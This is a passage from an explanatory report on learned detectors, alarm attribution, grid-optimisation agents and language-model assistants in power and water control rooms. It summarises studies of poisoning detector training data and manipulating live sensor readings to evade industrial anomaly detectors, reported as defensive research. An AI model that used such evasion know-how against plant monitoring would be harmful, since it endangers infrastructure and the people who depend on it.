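A wrong map can also prevent the estimator from finding any solution. *Graph Neural Network-Assisted Methods for Resolving State Estimator Divergence* (Yildiz, Abur and colleagues, 2026) names unreported changes to the network as a cause. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a case in which two independent sets of data links using ICCP, a protocol for exchanging data between control rooms, sent contradictory positions for the same equipment.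 Hundreds of devices outside the company's network seemed to switch on and off, two areas appeared to be cut off from the grid, and the estimator failed.

Staff have a chance to notice when an estimator fails outright, although the loss of one still contributed to the North American blackout of 2003. According to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations*, companies voluntarily reported 521 events involving energy management systems between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. There is no comparable count of wrong estimates that passed the residual check, because the check did not reveal them.

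### What learned detectors add

A standard state estimator processes each set of readings separately, while a learned forecaster can also use earlier readings. If all three meters in the table jumped from 100 to 110 megawatts at once, a forecaster might flag the jump. It would be less likely to catch an error that grew over several weeks or was already in the training data.

Detectors that reconstruct current readings miss much the same false readings as the residual check. Xiao and Weng simulated grids with 14 to 200 nodes and changed the readings in ways that nearly obeyed the laws of circuits. They set the alarm limits so that 95% of normal readings would pass. In their main setting, 95.1% of the false readings passed the chi-squared check and 96.9% passed a learned reconstruction detector, so neither could tell them from normal data. When the changes were three times as large, 92.4% and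 94.6% still passed. Xiao and Weng think the learned detector did worse because it does not explicitly use the physical model.

Knowledge of the physical system can help detect manipulated readings. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) added constraints from the network's layout to a learned detector. In simulation, this detector separated normal from manipulated readings better than detectors that used data alone, but such a detector also depends on having the correct layout. A forecaster would also miss some consistent errors, as the replayed readings in Blakely's tests showed.

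Some researchers replace the state estimator with a neural network. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation* did this for a simulated grid with 118 nodes and corrupted between 10% and 50% of the inputs. The estimates became much less accurate, but errors stayed low when a conventional statistical test corrected the bad data first. Plant operators who adopt a learned model therefore have good reason to keep running the older checks on data before the model uses it.

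### Corrupted training data

Errors in archived training data can cause lasting harm, because the detector learns them as normal. An engineer might forget to label an attack or fault, mark its start and end at the wrong times, or merge two exports carelessly. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues tested how much such errors affect 11 detectors, using the SWaT water-treatment data.

The researchers corrupted the training data in three ways. The first added randomly chosen attack samples as if they were normal, and the second added the attack samples closest to the average normal reading. The third added random noise to some of the normal samples. The corrupted samples amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. With three repetitions, there were 396 runs on corrupted data and 33 on clean data. At 1%, the first two methods added about 2,800 attack samples to roughly 277,000 normal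 ones for most detectors, but five detectors trained on a smaller random subset.

The table shows each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest drop under any of the twelve kinds and amounts of corruption.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of training samples nearby | 0.876 | 0.660 |
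| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training samples | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one sample | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding from a few combinations | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | Rarity of each sensor's value | 0.771 | 0.007 |
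| Cluster-based detector | Distance from the main clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Random cuts needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Squared distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data had the five largest drops when the data was corrupted, so anyone choosing by clean score alone would have picked one of the most vulnerable. With just 1% random attack samples, the recurrent autoencoder's score had already fallen from 0.881 to about 0.440, and the angle-based detector's from 0.874 to about 0.305.

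At worst, the three detectors that compare each reading with its neighbours scored between 0.20 and 0.22. That is no better than flagging every sample, which would score 0.22 because about 12% of the test samples were attacks. These detectors are so vulnerable because samples from one attack closely resemble each other. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, five mislabelled samples in the training data can be enough to make a similar attack look normal. PCA summarises the whole training set, so a small share of bad samples affects it much less.

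Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a detector. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but it missed 42% of attack samples even when trained on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the support vector machine, whose scores were moderate with clean data and fell only slightly with corrupted data. The two neural networks' scores fell much more than PCA's, even though they had the advantage of settings chosen partly for how well they coped with one kind of corruption.

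Added noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was very weak. Its standard deviation was 15% of each sensor's normal variation, which would increase the spread of an altered sensor's readings by only about 1%. Ozbek and colleagues tested no other noise level and no lasting bias, so their results do not cover a sensor that was miscalibrated throughout training.

All but one of the detectors used a random split between training and test data, which could distort the results in both directions. A test sample may come from moments before or after a training sample, which probably raises neighbour-based detectors' scores on clean data. The mislabelled samples came from the same attacks as the test samples, which probably made the damage look worse than it would be for a new kind of attack. The recurrent network kept the data in time order, but some of the mislabelled samples may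 have come from its own test period.

The study set thresholds using clean, labelled data even when the training data was corrupted. In a plant, the data for training and for setting thresholds would probably come from the same archive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 supposedly normal samples come from an unlabelled attack, and engineers set the threshold so that 1% of the samples exceed it. If the attack samples have the highest scores, they make up that entire 1%. The threshold then rises above every normal score, and a similar attack may barely reach it. This could happen to PCA as easily as to any other detector, but the study did not test it.

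### Manipulation through retraining

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tests how far an attacker could exploit the regular retraining of autoencoders. It assumes that the attacker controls sensor readings and knows everything about the detector. Only data that raised no alarm could be used for retraining.

In 106 of 120 combinations of settings tested on fixed recordings from the Tennessee Eastman simulator, manipulated retraining data made the detector miss a later attack that it should have caught. Twelve of the 14 manipulations that failed were against detectors that examined the longest sequences. Longer sequences may therefore offer some protection, although half of the manipulations against these detectors still succeeded.

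In a second experiment, the simulated plant and its controllers reacted to the false readings. The manipulation succeeded in all four scenarios, but a case could count as a success even if the detector raised an alarm immediately before the plant shut down. The experiment also assumed complete knowledge, which makes it close to a worst case. Still, it shows that excluding samples that raised an alarm is not enough to protect retraining. Slow faults cause the same problem when software updates the reference automatically.

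### Manipulation of live readings

An attacker can also change the readings that a trained detector receives, without tampering with its training. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 detectors on the SWaT and BATADAL water data. The simulated attacker could alter sensor readings and see whether the detector raised an alarm, but did not know how the detector worked.

Under the most effective manipulation, ten of the 14 detectors flagged almost none of the attack samples. The detection rate of a convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for local patterns, fell from 99% to zero. Five detectors also had an accuracy of zero, meaning they flagged the normal samples and missed the attacks. In a control room, operators would face many false alarms while the real attack triggered none.

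The support vector machine that Ghosh and colleagues tested flagged every attack sample, but only 12% of its flags were correct. That is about the share of attack samples in the data, so it was evidently flagging everything. These figures give little support for their conclusion that it remained somewhat robust. They conclude the same about a feedforward neural network, which flagged 98% of attack samples but also about 37% of normal ones. The network smooths its input first, which may have weakened the manipulation.

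Training detectors on manipulated examples gave limited protection. One detector trained this way still saw its detection rate fall from 85% to zero. Another kept a detection rate of 37%, but only about 5% of its flags were correct.

In three of the four pairs of detectors tested, readings manipulated to fool one detector also fooled the other 74% to 96% of the time. In the fourth pair, where one detector used sequences of readings and the other used readings from single moments, the rate was 12%. Using both kinds of detector together might therefore give some protection, although four pairs are too few to be sure.

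### Physical limits on manipulation

Manipulating readings in a real plant could be much harder than these detection rates suggest, because the false readings must also be physically plausible. A reading outside the sensor's range would trigger a fixed alarm, and a tank level that rose with no inflow would look wrong to an engineer. Xiao and Weng also found that false readings were easier to detect when the attacker could change fewer meters.

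FEVA-ICS partly answers this objection, because it kept readings within valid ranges and preserved the usual relations between sensors and over time, and most detectors still failed. But it altered recorded data, so no controller reacted to the false values. A real plant would also probably not let an outsider test one reading after another against its detector.

The simulator experiment by Kravchik and colleagues gives better evidence about how the plant reacts. The controllers coped with small and medium changes, but large ones immediately triggered safety alarms and an abrupt shutdown. The same manipulation could succeed or fail depending on when it began. These limits made the researchers' task difficult, but all four scenarios still ended with the safety system shutting down the simulated plant, so that protection worked even after the detector had failed.

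## Finding the cause of an alarm during an alarm flood

After a correct anomaly alarm, the operator still has to find the fault. Even the small SWaT testbed has 51 sensors and actuators, and a large plant has thousands. Attribution methods narrow the search by giving each device a share of the detector's score and ranking the devices by share.

### Three ways to rank the sensors

The simplest method ranks sensors by raw error. The software squares each sensor's residual and sorts the results.

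Gradient-based methods measure how strongly each input affects the total error. In the basic version, a saliency map, the score of sensor j is

sⱼ = xⱼ × ∂E/∂xⱼ

where xⱼ is the sensor's recent readings, E is the average squared error over all sensors, and the derivative is how fast E would change if those readings changed slightly. A sensor with a small error of its own can therefore rank high if its readings distort the predictions for others.

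Replacement methods swap one sensor's readings for normal ones and recalculate the anomaly score. The further the score falls, the larger the share of it they assign to that sensor. In the earlier example of two pressure gauges with a correlation of 0.9, the reading (+1.5, −1.5) had a squared distance of 45. Replacing the first value with its average, 0, lowers this to 11.8. Replacing the second value gives the same result, so the method cannot identify which gauge is at fault.

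The replaced pair (0, −1.5) is still abnormal because its score exceeds the threshold of 9.21. Mishra, Patil and colleagues reduce this problem in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) by taking the replacement from past normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. When the second gauge reads −1.5, the first normally reads about −1.35, and that pair scores only 2.25.

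LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, three widely used methods, alter many inputs in different combinations and fit a simpler model to the detector's outputs, which requires running the detector many times for each alarm.

### How a control loop moves the error

Suppose three tanks stand in a row, each with a base of 10 square metres and a normal level of 3.00 metres. Controllers on the first two hold the level steady by adjusting the outlet valve to the next tank. The third tank supplies customers at a constant rate. The first tank's level sensor then freezes at 3.05 metres. The tank's controller opens the valve to lower the level, but the reading does not change, so the valve soon opens fully and passes 5 litres a second more than usual. The second tank's controller sends the extra water on to the third tank, where the level rises by 3 centimetres a minute.

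The table shows the tanks after ten minutes. Each sensor has a typical error of 5 centimetres. A simple model always predicts 3.00 metres.

| Tank | Real level | Sensor reading | Residual in typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (frozen sensor) | 2.70 m | 3.05 m | 1.0 |
| Second | 3.01 m | 3.01 m | 0.2 |
| Third | 3.30 m | 3.30 m | 6.0 |

Ranking the sensors by raw error puts the third tank's sensor first, although that sensor is working correctly. An operator who relied on the ranking might restrict the flow into the third tank while the first tank continued to empty.

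The frozen sensor has the largest error for the first minute and a half, but the detector would not have raised an alarm in that time. For three uncorrelated sensors, the 99% threshold for the squared distance is 11.3, and the score takes more than five minutes to reach it. By then the third tank's error is over three times as large as the first's.

*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses a similar attack on a water treatment plant, in which the attacker fixed the feed tank's level reading at a low value. The tank overflowed, and readings further downstream showed the consequences. The method maps which readings depend on each other but not the direction of the dependence, so telling cause from effect still requires knowledge of the control logic and the order of events.

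### How often the ranking finds the right device

In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested these methods on 156 manipulations of individual sensors and actuators. Sixty-seven came from 47 staged attacks on SWaT and WADI. The researchers created the other 89 on the Tennessee Eastman simulator by shifting a value by two to five standard deviations.

Fung and colleagues used five detectors. An autoregressive model and a statistical method called PASAD treat each sensor separately. The other three are neural networks, one convolutional (CNN) and two recurrent (GRU and LSTM), that predict each sensor from the last 50 samples of all sensors. For every manipulation that a detector caught, they ranked the devices by raw error at the moment of the first alarm and checked where the manipulated device ranked.

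| Detector | Manipulations caught | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | Average position, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 38% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 30% |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 19% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 14% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 17% |

A random ranking would put the manipulated device at an average position of about 50%. Even with the CNN, the top-ranked device was wrong in six cases out of ten. Kravchik and Shabtai's earlier results looked much better, with eight of ten SWaT attacks located from a few of the highest errors, but they evaluated only those ten attacks. The two statistical detectors probably did worst because they cannot account for relations between sensors, so they also flag healthy devices that respond to the manipulated one.

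Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA are more elaborate than raw error, but at the moment of the alarm they all ranked the manipulated device lower on average than raw error did, with all three networks.

Much of the difficulty came from the timing of the detections. Of the networks' 302 detections, 146 came within the first 50 samples, when the model's input still contained normal data from before the manipulation. Another 125 came after 100 samples or more, when the effects had spread. Only 31 came in between, when the rankings were generally best. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down a reverse-osmosis sequence. The false reading alone did not trigger the GRU detector, which raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, after many other readings had changed.

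Fung and colleagues then gave the methods a window of data that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA became the best method for all three networks, with an average position of 8% to 11%. An operator does not know the start time during an incident, but engineers could apply LEMNA to archived data afterwards and try several possible start times, since it did about as well on manipulations that the detectors had missed.

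### What kinds of fault are hardest to locate

Even with the right window, the result depended on the type of device. The table gives the range of average positions (lower is better) across the three networks.

| Manipulated device | Raw error | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 15–16% | 8–9% |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 31–39% | 3% |
| Actuator with fixed states, such as on and off | 33–36% | 25–29% |

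The methods treat "on" and "off" as numbers on a scale, which probably explains the poor results in the last row. This is a serious weakness for a waterworks, where many pumps and valves have only two states.

Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones, and gradual ones were harder still. On five simulated sensors, Fung and colleagues compared a false value that jumped to a new level with one that rose steadily to the same level. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the jump and 1,232 seconds to detect the gradual rise. The manipulated sensor's average position in LEMNA's ranking went from 12% to 55%, no better than chance, while its position when ranked by raw error went only from 8% to 15%. The sample is small, but slow instrument failure is common in working plants.

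No single method was best throughout, so Fung and colleagues combined raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA, giving saliency maps and LEMNA extra weight for actuators. The combination beat each method on its own and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. They compared different weights on the same manipulations they used to evaluate the combination, so the gain could be smaller in another plant.

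The researchers also asked seven people who work with control systems, several of them in security, how useful such lists would be. They gave a list of ten devices an average rating of 4.29 out of 5 if it omitted the right device 5% of the time, and 1.57 if it did so 40% of the time. With error rates close to those of the combined method, average ratings ranged from 2.00 for a list of two devices to 3.14 for a list of twenty. Three of the seven described false alarms as a problem, including "wild goose chases".

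### Later tests

Results from 2025 confirm that attribution at the moment of detection is difficult. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* proposed a method that scores pairs of devices as well as single ones, since a pump and a level sensor may look abnormal only in combination. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) averaged the method's rankings over the 50 samples after each alarm. On SWaT, the top-ranked device was correct only about 7% of the time with the new method and 6% with SHAP or LEMNA. For attacks on several devices at once, the new method reached 25% and SHAP and LEMNA 10%, but these figures cover only the eight such attacks that the detector caught.

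On WADI, the same methods did far better. When an attack targeted a single device, SHAP ranked that device first 71% of the time, LEMNA 70% and the new method between 53% and 56%. An operator therefore cannot assume that results from one water plant apply to another. Avdalović and colleagues left out ranking by raw error, which was the best single method at detection time in the 2024 study.

Mishra and colleagues report better results on SWaT with their matched replacements. On average, the top three places contained 54% of the manipulated devices, compared with 39% for the best earlier method they tested and 6% for a standard version of SHAP. The top ten places contained 69%. These results can't be compared directly with those of Fung and colleagues because Mishra and colleagues averaged over the whole of each attack instead of testing only at the first alarm.

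The same comparison included methods that try to infer cause and effect from the data, a possible solution to the three-tank problem. Two of them ranked none of the manipulated SWaT devices in the top three, and another ranked 29% of them there. Engineers can supply the causal links themselves, but *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) notes that relying on expert knowledge makes this approach hard to extend to complex systems.

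### When alarms arrive faster than people can assess them

Attribution tests usually deal with one alarm at a time, but a serious disturbance can set off dozens. Under the main standards for alarm systems, ISA-18.2 in the United States and the international IEC 62682, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten per operator in ten minutes is an alarm flood.

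Alarm floods can occur even when the average alarm rate is low. If an operator receives 120 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of the day, the day's average is 0.8 alarms per ten minutes, which is within the acceptable rate.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is the best-known example. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff tried to keep a unit running. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concludes that they should have shut it down. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. The screens gave no overview of the process that might have revealed the problem. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Divided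 equally, that was about 125 per operator every ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which a flood begins. HSE found that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

The refinery had no learned detectors. A detector that compared the valve's reported position with flows and levels might have flagged the mismatch before the alarm flood began. But an attribution method could have pointed to the rising level instead of the valve, whose false "open" signal looked normal.

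### Whether learned tools reduce the flood

Learned detectors can add to a flood because one disturbance can trigger many of them. In the three-tank example, a single detector for the whole site would raise one alarm, whereas separate detectors for each tank, valve and flow could raise several for the same frozen sensor. If a site has fifty detectors and a disturbance triggers twelve of them within ten minutes, they cause a flood even before the fixed limit alarms sound. If each detector makes a decision every 30 seconds and the software reports every flag separately, those twelve could produce 240 entries in ten minutes. Counting consecutive flags from one detector as a single alarm would reduce that to twelve.

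Even on a quiet day, fifty detectors that each raised three false alarms would produce 150 alarms, about the daily total that is acceptable for one operator under the standards.

Alarm-grouping software is designed to replace many entries with one. It can group alarms that occur close together in time, that have often occurred together in the past, or that come from equipment shown as connected on a plant map. With a correct map, the software could put all the alarms from the three tanks under one heading and suggest that the operator start with the first tank. However, it may also include alarms from a second fault that occurs during the same disturbance. If the second tank starts to leak while its neighbours are in alarm, the software could hide the new alarm among those caused by the frozen sensor. Grouping by past patterns is also least reliable when the plant has a combination of faults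 it has never had before.

Prioritisation helps operators decide which alarms to deal with first, but leaves the number of alarms unchanged. Engineers normally set priorities by how serious the consequences would be and how little time there is to act. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a simulated chemical plant in which one version of the alarm list marked high-priority alarms in red, medium in orange and low in yellow.

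An anomaly score is a poor substitute for such a priority, because an unusual reading is not necessarily dangerous. A harmless change of setpoint can score higher than a tank that is slowly emptying. The sample display in the survey by Fung and colleagues labelled devices "high" or "medium" in the same order as their anomaly scores, and an operator could mistake those labels for levels of urgency.

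The tests by Fung, Avdalović, Mishra and their colleagues measured how well the methods rank devices, but not how many alarms an operator would receive or how much sooner the operator would find the fault. The case for using attribution during a flood is therefore plausible but mostly untested. The combined method also needs 25 to 50 seconds to produce its best ranking, and at the Milford Haven rate another 10 to 20 alarms would arrive in that time.

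Until someone tests these tools during an alarm flood, plants could keep learned detectors off the main alarm list and show their results on a separate screen. This avoids adding to the flood, although busy operators may not look at the screen. Fung and colleagues recommend using attribution for investigations after the event, when engineers have time to check several devices and a wrong first suggestion does less harm.

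## How AI systems recommend actions to grid operators

Software can help power grid operators decide what to do before any alarm sounds. It identifies lines that are likely to carry more power than their ratings allow, a condition called congestion, and looks for ways to prevent it.

### From a forecast to a list of options

The software starts with a forecast of how much power customers will use and generators will produce at each point of the network. Advice for the next few minutes also uses the state estimator's picture of the grid, while advice for the next day relies on the planned network. From these inputs the software calculates the flow on every line. A fast version of this calculation, the DC approximation, ignores losses and differences in voltage:

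P = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

Here P is the flow, θᵢ and θⱼ are the voltage phase angles at the two ends of the line, and x is the line's reactance, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. If two lines connect the same two points, the one with half the reactance carries twice the power.

The software then screens for outages. Grid operators normally follow the N-1 rule, under which the loss of any one line or generator must not overload anything else. If line k fails, the flow on line l becomes

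fₗ′ = fₗ + dₗₖ fₖ

where fₗ and fₖ are the flows before the failure and dₗₖ is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l. Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 180 megawatts from north to south, or 60 each. If one fails, half its flow moves to each of the others, which then carry 60 + 30 = 90. At a total of 240 megawatts, they would carry 80 + 40 = 120, so the operator has to act even though no line is overloaded yet.

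One remedy is redispatch, which shifts generation from one plant to another. If a northern plant produces 40 megawatts less and a southern plant 40 more, the three lines carry a total of 200 megawatts, and if one line failed, the other two would carry exactly 100 each. If the southern plant's power costs €50 more per megawatt-hour, the shift costs €2,000 an hour. Germany's congestion costs were about €2.77 billion in 2024, according to *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025).

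The other main remedy is a topology change, which reconnects lines at a substation or switches a line in or out. Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines and generators connect, and a switch called a coupler that joins them. Suppose two 75-megawatt generators at one substation feed two lines, each rated at 90 megawatts, and the first line has half the reactance of the second. The first line carries 100 megawatts, which overloads it, and the second carries 50. If the operator puts one generator and one line on each busbar and opens the coupler, each line carries 75. Neither generator has to change its output, but a fault on either line would cut off a generator. The software therefore has to repeat the outage screening for every topology it considers.

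*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes how European operators identify congestion in a day-ahead or intraday forecast, then resolve it with topology changes, redispatch and countertrading (trading power between market zones to reduce the flow). Before an operator sees a proposal, the software normally checks it with a full AC power-flow calculation, which includes voltages and losses. It then sorts the proposals by criteria such as remaining overload, cost and the number of switches to operate.

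### Agents trained on a simulated grid

Finding good topology changes is difficult because there are so many possible changes to consider. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) uses a simulated grid of 118 substations. Each end of its 186 lines can connect to either of two busbars, as can each of its 62 generators, 91 loads and 7 storage units. That gives 2⁵³² possible topologies, a number with 161 digits.

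Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train programs, called agents, to find good changes to the grid. Many use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE, which has also run a series of contests on it. Every five minutes of simulated time, the agent receives the state of the grid and either acts or does nothing. Grid2Op then calculates the new flows and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long. The run ends if any customers lose power.

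The agent learns from a reward, a number that the simulator returns after each step. The program that won the 2022 contest used

R = e^(−u − 0.5n)

where n is the number of disconnected lines. If no line is overloaded, u is the amount by which the most heavily loaded line exceeds half its rating. Otherwise, u adds up that excess over all the overloaded lines. With three lines loaded to 80%, u is 0.3 and the reward is 0.74. With one line out and the other two at 120%, u is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and the reward falls to e^(−1.9), or 0.15.

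A much simpler reward can work better. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained agents on a grid with 14 substations, using runs of 8,064 steps, or 28 days. With the formula above, the agent kept the grid running for 93% of the steps on average. With a reward of 1 for each step the grid survived and 0 for a failure or an illegal action, the average rose to 98.4%. An agent that did nothing kept the grid running for 10.5% of the steps. The trained agents' figures are averages of the best results reached during four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

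Zetto and colleagues' agent combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and keeps the most promising. The search accounted for most of the agent's performance. A version without guidance from the network lasted almost as long as a guided one, 7,220 steps against 7,250, and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough for this task.

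### What the contests measured

The 2020 contest gave agents more than 70,000 topology actions and continuous control over generators. All the leading teams cut the list to 1,000 actions or fewer, and most told their agents to do nothing unless a line was close to its limit. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that every top-ten entry also simulated candidate actions before choosing one, because the teams did not fully trust decisions from learning alone.

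Contestants received 0 points for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, 80 for completing a week, and up to 100 for also cutting costs. A team from Baidu won both parts of the contest, scoring 59 in a test of resilience to line outages and 51 in a test with different shares of renewable energy. In the second test, a program that used no machine learning and tried 200 topology changes in a fixed order came second with 49.

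The outage test had 24 weeks, nine of which no agent completed. Almost all of those nine were in winter, when demand was highest. In the renewables test, the seven weeks that no agent completed had renewable shares of 27% or 32%. The agents had trained on shares from 10% to 30%, so the weeks at 27% were within their training range.

Grid2Op also gives agents complete and correct information about the grid at every step, so a high score is no evidence that an agent could handle a frozen meter or an outdated map of the grid.

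Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, adapted the 2022 winner to plan a day ahead. They added a setting, α, that lets an operator favour redispatch or switching, and tested it on about 245 simulated days with congestion.

| α | Remaining congestion (no action = 100%) | Switching (switching-only plan = 100%) | Redispatch (redispatch-only plan = 100%) |
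|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Combining the two remedies removed more congestion than either did alone, and at α = 0.5 it needed a fifth as much redispatch. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would avoid switching when the benefit is small.

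### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends topology changes for nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have added power that the lines were not built for. Operators use the tool in the evening, when they check whether the grid will be secure the next day.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that uses the DC approximation to calculate power flows for every allowed topology at every time of day, both with all lines in service and after each possible single outage. It allows at most three open couplers and requires at least two lines on each busbar, which rules out the two-generator split described above. It keeps the topologies that stay within the limits for longest.

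A plan for the day is a sequence of these topologies. The software gives each step in the sequence a penalty that depends on line loading and the amount of switching, then finds the sequence with the lowest total penalty. Repeating this with many different weightings produces too many plans for an operator to review, so the software groups similar ones and keeps 20 to 30. It checks these with the same AC power-flow program that the operators use and shows them in a table for the operator to compare and choose from.

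None of these steps uses a trained model, although TenneT's developers describe the tool as AI. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, but they left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a later article.

The first version in use was simpler than the full design because the search took too long and a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening could have overwhelmed the operators. TenneT ran the search separately on past days and gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which it intended to update about monthly. Each evening the software only checked the shortlist against the new forecast. The advice is therefore familiar, but in unprecedented conditions the best available plan may not be on the list.

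Other operators are working on similar tools. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had "partially developed and operational" topology tools, but it considers the technology to be at an early stage. In July 2026, POWER reported on a US project, led by Siemens Energy, that will rank switching options by risk, technical constraints and operators' preferences. Its first phase will produce only a prototype.

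Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission operator, describes an AI tool that already performs one routine task by itself. It determines how much control energy is needed to balance the grid and activates that amount. Operators keep an overview but don't approve each activation.

### Language-model assistants

A large language model can read material that an optimiser cannot, such as operating procedures and alarm messages. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), developed an early assistant called eGridGPT. NREL described it as the first research effort to use large language models for decisions in a grid control room. NLR's paper *eGridGPT* says the assistant is meant to analyse procedures, suggest actions, simulate them on a digital twin (a software copy of the grid) and then recommend the best one.

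By June 2026 the project had a narrower application. NLR's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) presents an alarm dashboard whose AI model runs on the control centre's own computers, so data doesn't have to leave the site.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory, described further uses for language models in *Connecting Minds* (2025), including reading documents and calling other software. In 2026 it began work on AI systems in a simulated control room. An announcement republished by AZoM describes plans to test tools from Amazon Web Services for cases such as shutting off power during wildfires and maintaining it during a hurricane, but reports no results. These tools combine learned patterns with explicit knowledge of physics, which PNNL hopes will reduce the false statements that language models sometimes generate.

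European researchers have released an open-source assistant, AINETUS. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, it combines reinforcement-learning agents with power-flow software and uncertainty estimates. It is also meant to alert the operator when it has too little data to work autonomously.

Many of these assistants leave the calculations to conventional software. If an operator asks which outage would overload a line, the language model chooses a program, fills in the inputs, runs it and puts the answer into words. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) connects language models to programs that screen outages and find the cheapest safe dispatch. It reports correct solutions on standard test grids with every model tested. *Grid-Orch* (2026) gives a language model 36 tools for studying local distribution networks.

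### Error rates on grid tasks

Without such tools, language models are poor at power-flow calculations. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested three models on a grid with only three nodes. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got within 5% of the right answer in 54% of 50 cases. Its average error tripled on the same kind of problem in a more structured format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got within 5% about 38% of the time, whatever the format. Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to use one for a calculation that ordinary software does reliably.

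EPRI tested AI models' engineering knowledge. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored best on difficult open-ended questions, but that the overall results were poor.

A tool-using model can still choose the wrong cases to calculate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a grid with 39 nodes and a total of 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 pairs that could fail together. Each program could check 80 pairs with a DC power-flow calculation and then had to report the 20 that would cause the worst overloads. The test used eight variations in load and generation.

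| Method | Pairs checked | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rank pairs by present loading, no language model | 80 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
| Combine three simple rankings, no language model | 80 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1% |

Ranking by present loading, the simplest sensible method, easily beat every language model. GPT-5.5 could have matched it, because that ranking was one of the tools it could call. GPT-5.5's results also differed greatly from one variation to the next. Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so most of those findings would never have reached an operator.

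The language models could also have called a redispatch tool to reduce the overloads, but none did. A scripted method that used the tool lowered the severity of the worst cases by about 8%. Mylonas and colleagues use "false-safe" to describe the conclusion, unsupported by any calculation, that an unsafe grid is secure. In a control room, a report that left out half the worst cases could easily lead to such a conclusion. The test covered only one small grid and ignored voltage problems, so it does not provide an error rate for a working control room.

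### When the forecast is wrong

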